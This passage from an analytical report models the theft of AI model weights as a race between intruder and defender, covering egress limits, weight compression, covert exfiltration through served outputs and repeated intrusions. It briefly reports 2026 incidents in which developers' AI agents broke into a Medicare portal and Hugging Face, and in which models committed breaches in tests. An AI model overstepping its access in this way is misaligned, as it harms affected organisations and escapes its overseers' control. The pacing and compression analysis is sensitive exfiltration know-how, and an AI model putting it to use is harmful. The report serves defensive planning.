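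The developer can easily correct this bias if it also knows about the thefts. It divides the number of intrusions that the defender stopped by the total number of days that all intrusions lasted, including those that ended in theft. With 100 intrusions, that gives 50 stops in 500 days, or the correct hazard of 0.1 per day. Leaving out the thefts gives 50 stops in 250 days, or 0.2 per day, which is twice the correct hazard.

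Mandiant's dwell times are less vulnerable to this bias because they include intrusions discovered after the damage was done. But a theft can make discovery more likely, since the stolen data may turn up for sale, or less likely, since the intruder may leave and stop producing traces. Detection times recorded after a theft are therefore a doubtful guide to how long the defender would have needed if the intruder had still been active.

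### Why better records cannot establish independence

Even with complete records of the exact time and outcome of every intrusion, a developer could not tell whether T_A and T_D are independent. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that, for competing risks in general, any pair of dependent times has a corresponding pair of independent times that would produce exactly the same records.

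This is because such records determine only the hazard of theft, h_A(t), and the hazard of being stopped, μ(t), at each time t among intrusions still under way. Suppose the time to theft and the time to being stopped were independent and had these same hazards. The chance that an intrusion is still under way at time t would still be exp(−∫₀^t [h_A(u) + μ(u)] du), and the chance that it ends in theft during the next short interval dt would still be that number times h_A(t) dt. Every figure that the developer could calculate from its records would therefore be the same whether or not the two times are independent.

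One reason to expect T_A and T_D to be dependent is that a skilled intruder is likely to be both fast and quiet, so a short T_A tends to go with a long T_D. As an invented example with single-stage attacks, suppose half of all intruders are skilled, with a theft hazard of 0.4 per day and a hazard of being stopped of 0.1 per day. For the unskilled half, the two hazards are swapped. The defender would need 6.25 days on average to stop a randomly chosen intruder. But among intruders fast enough to finish within a day, 78 per cent are skilled, and the average rises to 8.3 days.

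Both groups leave the race at the same total rate of 0.5 per day, so they remain equally common among the intrusions still under way. In the records, the hazards of theft and of being stopped are therefore both constant at 0.25 per day. The records would look the same if every intruder had those two hazards. P is 50 per cent in either case, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts when the defender becomes faster.

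| Hazard of being stopped | P if half the intruders are skilled | P if all intruders are alike |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50% | 50% |
| Doubled for every intruder | 39% | 33% |
| Ten times higher for every intruder | 16% | 9% |

An analyst who assumed independence would overestimate the benefit of faster detection here, because skilled intruders commit most of the remaining thefts and are still hard to catch in time. Tsiatis's result implies that collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the error.

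If investigators can tell from an intruder's methods which group they belong to, the analyst can calculate P separately for each group. Mandiant takes a small step in this direction by reporting a separate median for espionage. The records also set limits on T_D that hold even if the attacker's and defender's times are not independent. In the running example, the defender has stopped 55 per cent of intruders by day 10, and another 29 per cent have finished the theft. T_D must therefore be 10 days or less in at least 55 per cent of cases and at most 84 per cent, since the defender has not finished in the rest.

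A red-team exercise can avoid the problem by continuing after one side has won. The referee lets the red team carry on after the defenders could have shut it out, and lets the defenders carry on after the red team has copied a set of dummy weights, so both times are recorded for the same attack. Mandiant recommends using red teams to measure detection and response times, but does not recommend continuing the exercise in this way. The defenders would have to carry out their response on paper, so the recorded R would probably be shorter than in practice.

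### Timelines from AI developers

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, Google discovered the copying about a year and a half after it began. According to the US indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, he copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software of its supercomputing centres to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The indictment does not accuse him of taking model weights. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and found the earlier ones when it went back through its records. By then, seven months had passed since the main series of uploads ended.

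If Google's logs had gone back only 90 days, it could not have found any of those earlier uploads. The theft would then have appeared to begin in the same month it was discovered.

Ding already had access to the files, so he could skip the break-in and most later stages. If an insider in the running example has to complete only the last 2-day stage, P rises from 0.40 to 0.83. This is a single case, and it became public because Google eventually noticed, so it cannot show how common such thefts are.

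Three intrusions in 2026 involved AI developers' own agents, but none was a theft of weights. In June, agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had committed breaches during tests, the earliest in April.

The three months between April and July give only an upper limit on Anthropic's detection time, because a company may recognise an intrusion long before it tells the public. The defender's position was also unusual in all three incidents, because the developer was running the intruder and could switch it off. A developer cannot switch off an outside thief, so one that stopped its own agents within hours would have learned little about R in a theft of its weights.

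## Copying the weights out while being watched

Public records contain almost no figures for how long thieves take to copy a full set of model weights, but a developer can calculate a minimum time for this last stage by dividing the size of the file by the maximum rate at which data can leave. The developer can set that maximum with an egress limit.

### A stage whose length the defender can set

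Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte and the egress limit is 10 megabits per second. A terabyte is 8 million megabits, so the copy takes 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days. An intruder's skill does not shorten this time, provided that the limit holds and the whole terabyte has to go through it.

In the running example, the last of the five stages took 2 days on average. The table replaces that stage with a 1-terabyte copy at various limits. The other four stages and the hazard of being stopped, μ = 0.1 per day, stay the same.

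| Egress limit | Time to copy | Chance that the intruder completes the copy | Theft probability, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 99% | 48% |
| 100 megabits per second | 0.9 days | 91% | 44% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 40% | 19% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Limiting the transfer rate makes little difference until copying the weights takes about as long as the defender takes to detect and respond. The copying time is nearly fixed, which helps the defender. The attacker's chance of success is 19 per cent, but it would be 25 per cent if copying were a memoryless stage averaging 9.3 days. A slow copy also moves the critical detection point later, so the defender can detect the theft later and still have time to stop it.

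### How many days a theft needs

An intruder can get round part of this delay by making the file smaller. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attacker who already controls a server that runs the model for customers. The defender checks that all outgoing traffic has the expected format, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that they control. The copy then takes

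t = (model size × fraction remaining after compression) / (daily output per account × number of accounts × usable share of the output)

days. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the attacker each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^t. This is the constant-hazard formula e^(−μt) with μ = −ln(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small.

Brown and colleagues base their estimates on a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They allow the attacker at most 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and at most a tenth of those accounts' output. They set p at 0.1 per cent and assume that compression shrinks the file to 1/32 of its size. The following results use the highest of these values in the formula.

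| What each customer receives daily | Output per account | Uncompressed copy | Success | Compressed copy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same and 1 image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

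Compression decides the outcome only for the text service. In the other three, the attacker would probably succeed without it. To address this, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, speech and video, and limiting the traffic between them. Only text then has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights, as in the first row.

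### What the compression experiments found

Developers compress models to make them run faster, but these models have to work in their compressed form. A thief can expand the file after the theft and retrain the model to repair the damage from compression. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a model can be compressed this way. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, repeated the process on the remaining errors, then expanded the model and trained it on ordinary text.

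They tried this on two openly available models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The original models scored 56.5 and 70.5 per cent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Accuracy after retraining | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 1.0 |
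| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 22.0 |

Retraining the smaller model used 1 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training text. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model with random weights in the same way, it scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed file. A leading method designed for running compressed models did no better than guessing at 1.15 bits but matched the new method on the larger model at 3 bits, so retraining has an advantage only when the compression is severe.

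The 1.15-bit result is 14-fold compression, though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold without loss of performance. The loss depends on the measure. The model's accuracy on MMLU barely fell, but its error in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 nats per token, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third. Neither measure shows how well a recovered model would do long tasks such as writing software.

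The thief may also save less by compressing the weights if the developer has already compressed them. Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly serve models at 2-fold or 4-fold compression. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1.15 makes the file only 3.5 times smaller.

Suppose the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 per cent and an uncompressed copy takes 180 days. The intruder then succeeds in 16 per cent of attempts. Compressing the weights 3.5-fold shortens the copy to 51 days and raises the success rate to 60 per cent, and 16-fold compression shortens it to 11 days and raises the rate to 89 per cent. In general, k-fold compression raises the success probability from P to P^(1/k). To offset 16-fold compression, the developer would have to cut the egress limit to one-sixteenth or raise p from 1 to 15 per cent.

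The developer could also try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model so that its weights had fewer of the regularities that compression relies on, but the compressed file was only 3 to 10 per cent larger. A 10 per cent larger file would add about a day to the 11-day copy and reduce the intruder's chance of success from 89 to 88 per cent.

### From small models to large ones

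The 32-fold compression in the GPT-4 estimate is greater than any in the accuracy tests, and Brown and colleagues call it extreme. They expect large models to tolerate it because the error in the individual weights fell as models grew. For Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But they ran no full evaluations of the Llama models, and a small average error in the weights does not guarantee that a model still works, since some weights matter far more than others.

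The accuracy results don't allow a fair comparison between the two models either. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy at 11-fold compression than the smaller one did at 28-fold, but it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many. The experiments therefore don't show how compressible a leading model is. A cautious developer would plan for at least the 14-fold reduction of the small model, because a state intelligence service could afford far more retraining than the researchers could.

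### What the success formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the attacker can already read the unencrypted weights. In the running example, the attacker gets that far 48 per cent of the time, so an 89 per cent chance of completing the copy would mean a 43 per cent chance overall of stealing the weights.

Compression adds another stage, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the computing it requires. The attacker has to do that computing on the developer's machines, where the defender might notice it. If the hazard of detection is the same during compression as during the copy, compression is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves. A 16-fold reduction saves 169 days from a 180-day copy, which leaves time for slow and careful computing. It saves less than 9 days from the 1-terabyte copy at 10 megabits per second.

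The daily chance of detection, p, matters just as much as the compression. At a p of 0.1 per cent, the defender takes nearly three years on average to notice. Brown and colleagues justify this value by assuming that attackers adjust their activity to keep p low, and call it highly situational. The median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases would correspond to a constant p of about 0.6 per cent, which lowers the chance of completing the compressed 188-day copy from 83 to about 34 per cent. A p of 1 per cent lowers it to 15 per cent.

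Using an average p also understates the risk, as averaging does for any hazard that varies between intruders. An intruder who is equally likely to face a p of 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent has a 41 per cent chance of completing the 188-day copy, but the formula gives less than 0.01 per cent if p is set to the average of those two values.

This model treats containment as instantaneous. If containment instead takes a fixed time R, detection stops the theft only if it happens before the critical detection point, and the attacker's chance of success becomes (1 − p)^(t−R). For the 11-day copy, a 3-day containment raises that chance only from 89 to 92 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and from 31 to 42 per cent when p is 10 per cent. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker can copy out 324 gigabytes during a 3-day containment. That is a third of the uncompressed terabyte, but more than four times the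 72 gigabytes left after 14-fold compression, so even an alarm at the start of the compressed copy would come too late.

Brown and colleagues also assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. This is plausible if whole layers of the network are missing. But a compressed copy is partial in a different sense, because it keeps every weight at low precision. Suppose again that an uncompressed copy takes 180 days and p is 1 per cent. For the small model, going from 1.15 to 0.58 bits per parameter would shorten the theft from 13 days to 6.5 and raise the chance of success from 88 to 94 per cent, but would lower accuracy by 6.5 points. An intruder who expects to be caught soon may prefer the worse copy. T_A therefore depends on how good a copy the intruder wants, which makes the end of the race less definite than it is in the model.

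In a moving target defence, the developer regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo much of this. They recovered a single altered layer easily, although relearning a whole model at once was much harder. They prefer forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record when and where a copy was made. The marks survived further training, but Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove them. Watermarks may help investigators after a theft, but they don't directly affect P because the race is over by then.

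### The best pace for the intruder

Doubling the number of accounts halves the copying time and leaves p unchanged. Under this formula, an attacker should always copy as fast as possible, limited only by the assumed maximum of 200,000 accounts. Greater activity might increase the rate of detection, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this.

Suppose the intruder has to copy an amount of data V at a rate of v per day, so the copy takes V/v days. If the hazard is a constant μ per day, the intruder succeeds with probability e^(−μV/v), which rises with v. This would describe a defender who might find the intruder's malware on any day, whatever the intruder is doing.

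Now suppose the hazard depends on volume, for example because the defender inspects a random sample of outgoing data. If each gigabyte carries a small chance η of detection, the hazard per day is ηv. Over V/v days this adds up to ηV, so the chance of success is e^(−ηV) at any pace, because a faster copy is riskier each day but takes proportionally fewer days.

Large flows might also be disproportionately easy to detect. If the hazard per day rises with the square of the pace, slow copying is safer. If instead an alarm sounds only above a fixed daily amount, the intruder can copy just under that amount without triggering it. The table compares these cases for a hypothetical theft of 1,000 gigabytes. The hazards in the first three rows all equal 0.1 per day at a pace of 100 gigabytes a day.

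| What detection depends on | 20 GB a day for 50 days | 100 GB a day for 10 days | 500 GB a day for 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.7% | 37% | 82% |
| Volume | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Square of the pace | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| An instant block above 150 GB a day | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same block, and elapsed time | 0.7% | 37% | 0% |

An intruder who faced the hazards in both the first and third rows would do best copying 100 gigabytes a day, the rate at which the two hazards are equal. The chance of success would be 14 per cent at that rate, and below 1 per cent at 20 or 500 gigabytes a day.

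Compression helps the intruder in every row because it reduces V. Even when pace makes no difference, sending a sixteenth of the data cuts exposure to random inspection to a sixteenth. In the fourth row, a smaller file lets the intruder finish sooner without crossing the threshold.

An appendix by Brown and colleagues describes an attacker of this last kind, who has to keep outgoing traffic below an alarm threshold and finish within a limited time. If the threshold is L per day, the attacker can take at most L multiplied by the number of days available. Brown and colleagues also require that compressing, reassembling and retraining the model take less than a set fraction of the computing needed to train it from scratch, since otherwise the theft would hardly be worthwhile.

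### Why a rate limit needs a running total

An egress limit by itself only delays the theft. At a limit of L per day, an intruder whom nobody ever notices has the weights after V/L days. Detection that depends on elapsed time is also weak by itself, because without a limit the copy may finish in hours. Together, they reduce the intruder's probability of success to e^(−μV/L), so halving the limit has the same effect as doubling the hazard, μ. The fraction of intruders who are never detected, q, remains a problem unless the limit is so low that copying the weights would take longer than they stay valuable.

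Volume accounting directly addresses attackers who copy the weights out slowly. The developer keeps a running total of the data that has left and cuts off the traffic once the total exceeds a budget B. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

A total needs a rate limit in turn, because counting and cutting off take time. If the traffic continues for w days after the total passes B, the most that can leave is

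B + L × w.

Compressing a terabyte of weights 14-fold leaves 72 gigabytes to copy. With a budget of 20 gigabytes and a w of 1.5 days, a rate limit of 10 megabits per second, or 108 gigabytes a day, lets up to 182 gigabytes out, so the intruder gets everything. At 2 megabits per second the maximum is 52 gigabytes, which is not enough. Without the budget, the same limit would let the whole file out in 3.3 days. The budget stops an intruder who copies slowly, and the rate limit restricts how much one who copies quickly can take before the developer reacts.

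This is more complicated for a real service, which must also send data to customers. In the GPT-4 estimate, 100 million users receive 3 terabytes of text a day, almost the size of the uncompressed model. If the developer compares the total sent with what customers should have received and tolerates a discrepancy of 1 per cent, an attacker could take 30 gigabytes a day within that tolerance. At that rate, copying the whole model would take 120 days, or under 4 days after 32-fold compression. The attacker in the threat model also hides data in answers that already count as legitimate traffic, so the total need not rise.

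The developer can reduce the legitimate traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024, proposes keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the protected data centre's boundary. The weaker model predicts most of what the stronger one writes, so only the information needed to correct its predictions has to cross. An experiment with small models compressed the output to below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, a word needs about 1.4 bits instead of 48. This 34-fold reduction would cancel the intruder's 32-fold compression if the intruder could still use only a tenth of the output. That share could rise, because hidden data may be harder to spot in a compressed stream.

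Redwood Research also estimates whether a limit on total uploads could make theft impossible. Suppose a future model's weights take up 100 terabytes after compression, and the model writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the weights. At 1 bit per token, which is closer to the experiment, they come to 100 terabytes, and the limit no longer rules out theft. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 takes up 1 terabyte after compression. With the 32-fold compression that Brown and colleagues assume, their GPT-4 would take up only 0.11 terabytes. Scaling the future model down in the same way gives about 11 terabytes, barely more than the 10 terabytes of books in the optimistic case.

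The post gives a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they are a useful defence even without a guarantee. These are one researcher's guesses, and he says he is not a security expert. The second claim is better supported, since an intruder who can use only a small share of the traffic still needs a long time to copy the weights out.

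Strict limits on ordinary output would harm legitimate users, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further for the most capable models by having a less capable model write the text for customers and send questions to the more capable one. Only short answers with a fixed number of bits would leave the protected servers. This would lower L without cutting off customers, but would give them less direct use of the more capable model.

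### What Anthropic publishes about its limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company has put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic described these as more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new security controls. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its systems can block the traffic. In a race model, this shortens R as well as lengthening T_A, because nobody has to read an alert before an automatic block takes effect. But an intruder who stays below the level that counts as unusual would avoid the block.

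Anthropic says it aims to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the network. It had not reached that point in May 2025. The security standard behind the controls also does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, and they are the intruders most likely to have the patience to copy the weights slowly.

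More recent plans go beyond limiting bandwidth. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by October 19 it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models for customers in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

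The company has also built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a particular set of weights. It could expose an intruder who alters answers to hide data in them, which counting bytes cannot do. If the prototype checks a fixed share of all outputs, its detection hazard depends on volume, so the intruder gains nothing by going faster or slower.

The public roadmap gives no egress limit, and Anthropic says it has removed some details to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate V/L for its models, but Anthropic can. It could test the result by having a red team send out a dummy file the same size as its compressed weights.

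## Intruders who are evicted and return

The theft probability, P, describes a single attempt. An intruder whom the defender shuts out may break in again, and the weights will still be there. If the attempts are independent and P is the same each time, the chance of at least one theft in N attempts is

1 − (1 − P)^N.

With a P of 0.1, five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of theft. A developer that expects ten attempts a year and wants at most a 10 per cent chance of theft that year needs a P of about 0.01.

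In the running example P is 0.40, and an attempt lasts 6.0 days on average, whoever wins. An intruder who returns immediately after every eviction takes an average of 2.5 attempts and 14.9 days to steal the weights, compared with 10 days on an undefended network. The defender wins 60 per cent of the races but delays the theft by only five days. If the intruder needs 30 days to find a new way in after each eviction, the average rises to 60 days, most of them between attempts.

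### What each side keeps from the last attempt

Returning intruders rarely start from nothing, since they may remember the network's layout or still have a hidden way in, such as a backdoor that survived the clean-up. But the defender now knows what some of their tools look like. The table makes one change to the running example after the first eviction and keeps it for all later attempts.

| What changes after the first eviction | P on each later attempt | Theft within two attempts | Theft within five attempts |
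|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| The intruder works twice as fast | 62% | 77% | 99% |
| The intruder keeps a foothold and skips two stages | 58% | 75% | 98% |
| The hazard of being stopped doubles | 19% | 51% | 74% |
| The intruder works twice as fast and the hazard doubles | 40% | 64% | 92% |

The last row matches the first because P depends only on the ratio of the intruder's rates to the defender's.

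If P_k is the theft probability on attempt k, given that all earlier attempts failed, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) … (1 − P_N).

As attempts continue, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty unless P_k falls fast enough that the sum of all the P_k is finite. A defender who learns once and then stops only postpones the theft. If the hazard instead doubles after every eviction, P_k falls from 40 per cent on the first attempt to 19, 5 and 0.8 per cent on the next three, and an intruder who never gives up has only a 54 per cent chance of ever succeeding.

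Attempts can also be dependent when neither side learns anything. Suppose half of all intruders have a P of 0.2 and the other half have no chance. The average P is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one of an intruder's five attempts succeeds is 34 per cent instead of 41, because the incapable half fail every time. For a capable intruder the chance is 67 per cent, so a developer that worries mainly about capable intruders should not rely on the 34 per cent average.

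### A game in which detection sends the intruder back

Sandia's GPLADD model treats repeated attacks as a game with no fixed end. It builds on PLADD, in which a defender and an intruder make moves to take control of a single resource. The defender's moves work immediately, while the intruder's succeed only after a random delay. GPLADD links several of these contests in an attack graph, which shows the conditions the intruder has to satisfy and which conditions depend on others.

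In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021) apply GPLADD to an attack on a power grid. The intruder emails an employee, who has to follow a link to a malicious website. Software from the site then runs on the employee's computer, waits for access to an engineering workstation, reports back, moves to the workstation and finds the devices that control the grid. The intruder is then in a state called "Ready", able to strike but yet to do so. Detection at any step sends the intruder back to the beginning.

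Outkin and colleagues approximate this game with a Markov chain that moves once an hour. Each hour, the intruder advances, stays put or goes back to the start. The chance of advancing is the probability that the step takes less than an hour, multiplied by the probability that the defender does not detect the intruder in that hour. Outkin and colleagues take the inputs from published research and expert opinion, and call them rough approximations.

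Outkin and colleagues mainly measure the share of time that the intruder spends in Ready over an endless series of attempts. Better detection in Ready lowers this share more than better detection at any other step. The length of each visit explains this better than the reason they give, which is that the intruder spends most of the time in Ready. The defender has only a 5 per cent chance per hour of detecting an intruder in Ready, so a visit lasts 20 hours on average, while a visit to any other state lasts less than an hour and a half. The paper's own transition probabilities put the intruder in Ready only 17 per cent of the time, and in the first three states about 65 per cent.

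They also warn against relying on this late detection, because a defender who misses the intruder in Ready has no further chance to stop the attack. The same transition probabilities show another problem with it:

| Change to detection | Share of time in Ready | Average time until the intruder first reaches Ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100 hours |
| Doubled in Ready, from 5% to 10% per hour | 9% | 100 hours |
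| Doubled while the software waits for the workstation, from 25% to 50% per hour | 11% | 162 hours |

Detection in Ready shortens the intruder's stay there but cannot delay the first arrival. The earlier detection reduces the share slightly less, but it also delays the first success by two and a half days.

For a second version of the chain, Outkin and colleagues use test results from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE had replayed the known methods of the hacking group APT3 against detection products from twelve vendors. Outkin and colleagues take the share of vendors that detected a technique as the chance of detecting it. They define three defenders by the kinds of alert they can handle. The weakest acts only on artefacts already identified as malicious. The second also investigates specific alerts, and the third investigates vague ones as well.

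The three defenders each face two variants of the attack. In the second variant, the intruder reaches Ready without interruption about 80 per cent of the time against the weakest defender, 10 per cent against the middle one and 6 per cent against the strongest. Against the weakest defender, an intruder who keeps trying eventually reaches Ready and stays for good, because that defender cannot detect anything there.

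In the first variant, the strongest defender has a 67 per cent chance per step of detecting an intruder in Ready, compared with 42 per cent in the other variant. But the intruder reaches Ready without interruption about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent, because the defender is worse at several earlier steps. This supports the warning about late detection, though the two variants use different techniques, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving effort from one step to another.

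Using the share of vendors that detect a technique as the probability of detection is a bigger problem for repeated attempts, because a product that misses a technique once will probably miss it again. In the chain, a 42 per cent chance of detection per step removes the intruder from Ready after 2.4 steps on average. But a developer whose product misses the technique might never notice the intruder, who could safely use the same technique on every return.

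The chain also omits most of what the attacker and defender remember. GPLADD allows partial eviction, in which the intruder falls back only a few steps, but in the example eviction always sends them back to the start. Outkin and colleagues mention a defender who counts detections across all attacks and overhauls the system when the count reaches a threshold. To model that defender, the chain's state must also include the count.

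### Checking on a schedule

In GPLADD's grid example, the defender watches continuously. In the game Farhang and Grossklags built around Schwartau's time-based security, the defender checks the system only every I_D days. The attacker launches an attack every I_A days, and neither side knows when the other will first move. Protection time is the attack time, T_A, which is fixed. A check finds only completed attacks. Finding one takes a detection time d, and the defender then needs a reaction time R to restore the system.

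The defender's payoff is the share of time in control, minus the daily cost of checks and resets. Costs are in days of control, so a cost of 5 is as bad as losing control for five days. If the defender checks often enough to find and undo each attack before the next one starts (I_D ≤ I_A − T_A − d − R), the share of time in control is

1 − (I_D/2 + d + R)/I_A.

The attacker takes control when the attack is complete, waits half a checking interval on average for the next check, and keeps control during detection and reaction. Protection time drops out because it delays the start of the attacker's control without making it any shorter. If each check costs c, the best interval is

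I_D = √(2 × c × I_A),

provided that it is at least T_A + d + R and still short enough for the formula to apply. A longer interval leaves the attacker in control for longer, and a shorter one costs more in checks.

As an invented example, suppose attacks begin every 100 days and take 3 days, while detection and reaction take 1 day each. A check costs 0.5 and a reset costs 5. The best interval is then 10 days, and the defender is in control 93 per cent of the time. With other values, the square-root formula may give an interval outside its range, or a different kind of schedule may give a higher payoff. Farhang and Grossklags prove that the best interval is always one of at most seven candidates, so the defender picks the one with the highest payoff.

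The result reverses when checks are rare. If I_D exceeds I_A + T_A + d + R, the attacker is always in control by the time of the next check. The defender's share is then (I_A/2 + T_A)/I_D, because the defender keeps control from the end of one reset until the next attack begins and succeeds. This share depends on protection time but not on detection or reaction time.

Neither result helps much with model weights, because the defender never stops an attack in progress. In the 100-day example, the first attack begins by day 100, so the thief has the weights by day 103, even though the defender goes on to control the system 93 per cent of the time. Farhang and Grossklags call their assumption about detection pessimistic. If the defender can restore the system, the assumption only lowers the defender's payoff, but with weights it means the theft is complete before any check can help.

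### When responding costs more than it saves

A defender who can detect an attack in progress still has to decide whether to respond. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) models this choice as a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose probabilities and costs depend on the action taken at each step. The system can be operating normally, under attack or in security failure. The defender can wait, defend (for instance by killing a suspicious process) or reset the whole system. Kreidl looks for the policy with the lowest long-run average cost.

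The defender always knows which state the system is in. Waiting is best during normal operation and a reset is best after a failure, so the defender only has to decide what to do during an attack. In this invented example, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting each day and, once under way, a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each day unless the defender intervenes. Defending costs 4 a day and ends the attack half the time. A reset costs 10 and always works. The attack does no damage until it succeeds.

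| Response to an attack | Average cost per day | Average time between security failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.63 | 16 days |
| Defend | 0.70 | 71 days |
| Reset immediately | 0.91 | No failures |

Waiting costs the least, even though it allows by far the most failures. Defending costs more than the resets it avoids. If a reset always works, the choice between waiting and resetting immediately doesn't depend on how fast attacks succeed, whereas the outcome of a race depends on the intruder's speed as well as the defender's.

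The ranking changes when a reset may fail to undo the damage. In this example, if a reset restores security after a failure less than 14 per cent of the time, resetting at the first sign of attack is best, whatever the costs. For a developer, that figure is zero because resetting the servers never recovers stolen weights. Kreidl reaches the same conclusion for a catastrophic failure that resets cannot always repair.

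This is a reason to act early, but it does not show that every alarm justifies a shutdown. Kreidl assumes perfect and immediate detection, so the defender never responds to a false alarm and never loses the race before noticing the intruder. The model has also had little support from reviewers. A journal rejected the manuscript in 2010 because its reviewers considered the model too simple to have much practical relevance, and Kreidl describes the version posted in 2025 as essentially unreviewed.

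### Evicted intruders who need new tools

*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) describes a simulation in which two or more sides break into each other's networks. CNA, a US research organisation, developed it with funding from the US Navy. The simulation treats an intruder's progress through a network as a countdown whose length is drawn from a Poisson distribution. At every time step, each of the defender's tools has a chance of detecting the intruder. An evicted intruder has to start again with a new "weapon", which may be malware, a set of techniques or access to a real user's account. The old weapon no longer works against that defender, even for other teams on the intruder's side.

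Here the defender's learning limits how often an intruder can return. Each side takes time to develop new weapons, so if the defender evicts intruders faster than the attacker develops weapons, the attacks have to pause. In the running example, a similar wait of 30 days raised the average time to theft from 15 days to 60.

In the model, a defender can also leave a detected intruder in place and watch. The intruder may steal the weights in the meantime, but immediate eviction may miss a hidden foothold. For an intruder in the running example with three 2-day stages left, the chance of theft is 29 per cent if immediate eviction misses the foothold half the time and the intruder then has the same three stages left. If watching first reveals every foothold, the chance of theft is 1 per cent when one day of watching is enough, but 46 per cent when it takes five days.

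Spey and Rogozinski conclude that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at finding them. Their calculation assumes that the intruder stays for two years on average and that the defender runs one round of checks on each of 220 working days a year. That intruder has to escape 99.8 per cent of the rounds. A thief who needs only ten days can be much worse at hiding, since someone who escapes 90 per cent of daily checks has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten of them.

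Spey and Rogozinski partly validated the model by comparing its intrusion lengths with records in the VERIS Community Database. In the model, a simple intruder has the same chance of being detected at every step. They fitted that pattern separately to incidents recorded in days, weeks, months and years, because people tend to round to whole units. The fits explain between 79 and 95 per cent of the variation in how often each length occurs.

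Taken together, however, the four fits contradict a single constant hazard. They imply a daily chance of detection of about 25 per cent for incidents recorded in days, 6 per cent for those recorded in weeks, 0.9 per cent for months and 0.1 per cent for years. Mandiant's dwell times show the same falling pattern. The records also contain only detected intrusions, and the comparison does not test how the model handles eviction and return.

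In the simulation, an intruder who reaches a valuable part of the network earns points, and the intruder's side keeps them after the defender evicts the intruder. This rule is realistic for weight theft and fits it better than anything in the other three models. Spey and Rogozinski find that going straight for points works better than attacking the enemy's tools, and acknowledge that this partly follows from the rule.

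### Lost control and lost copies

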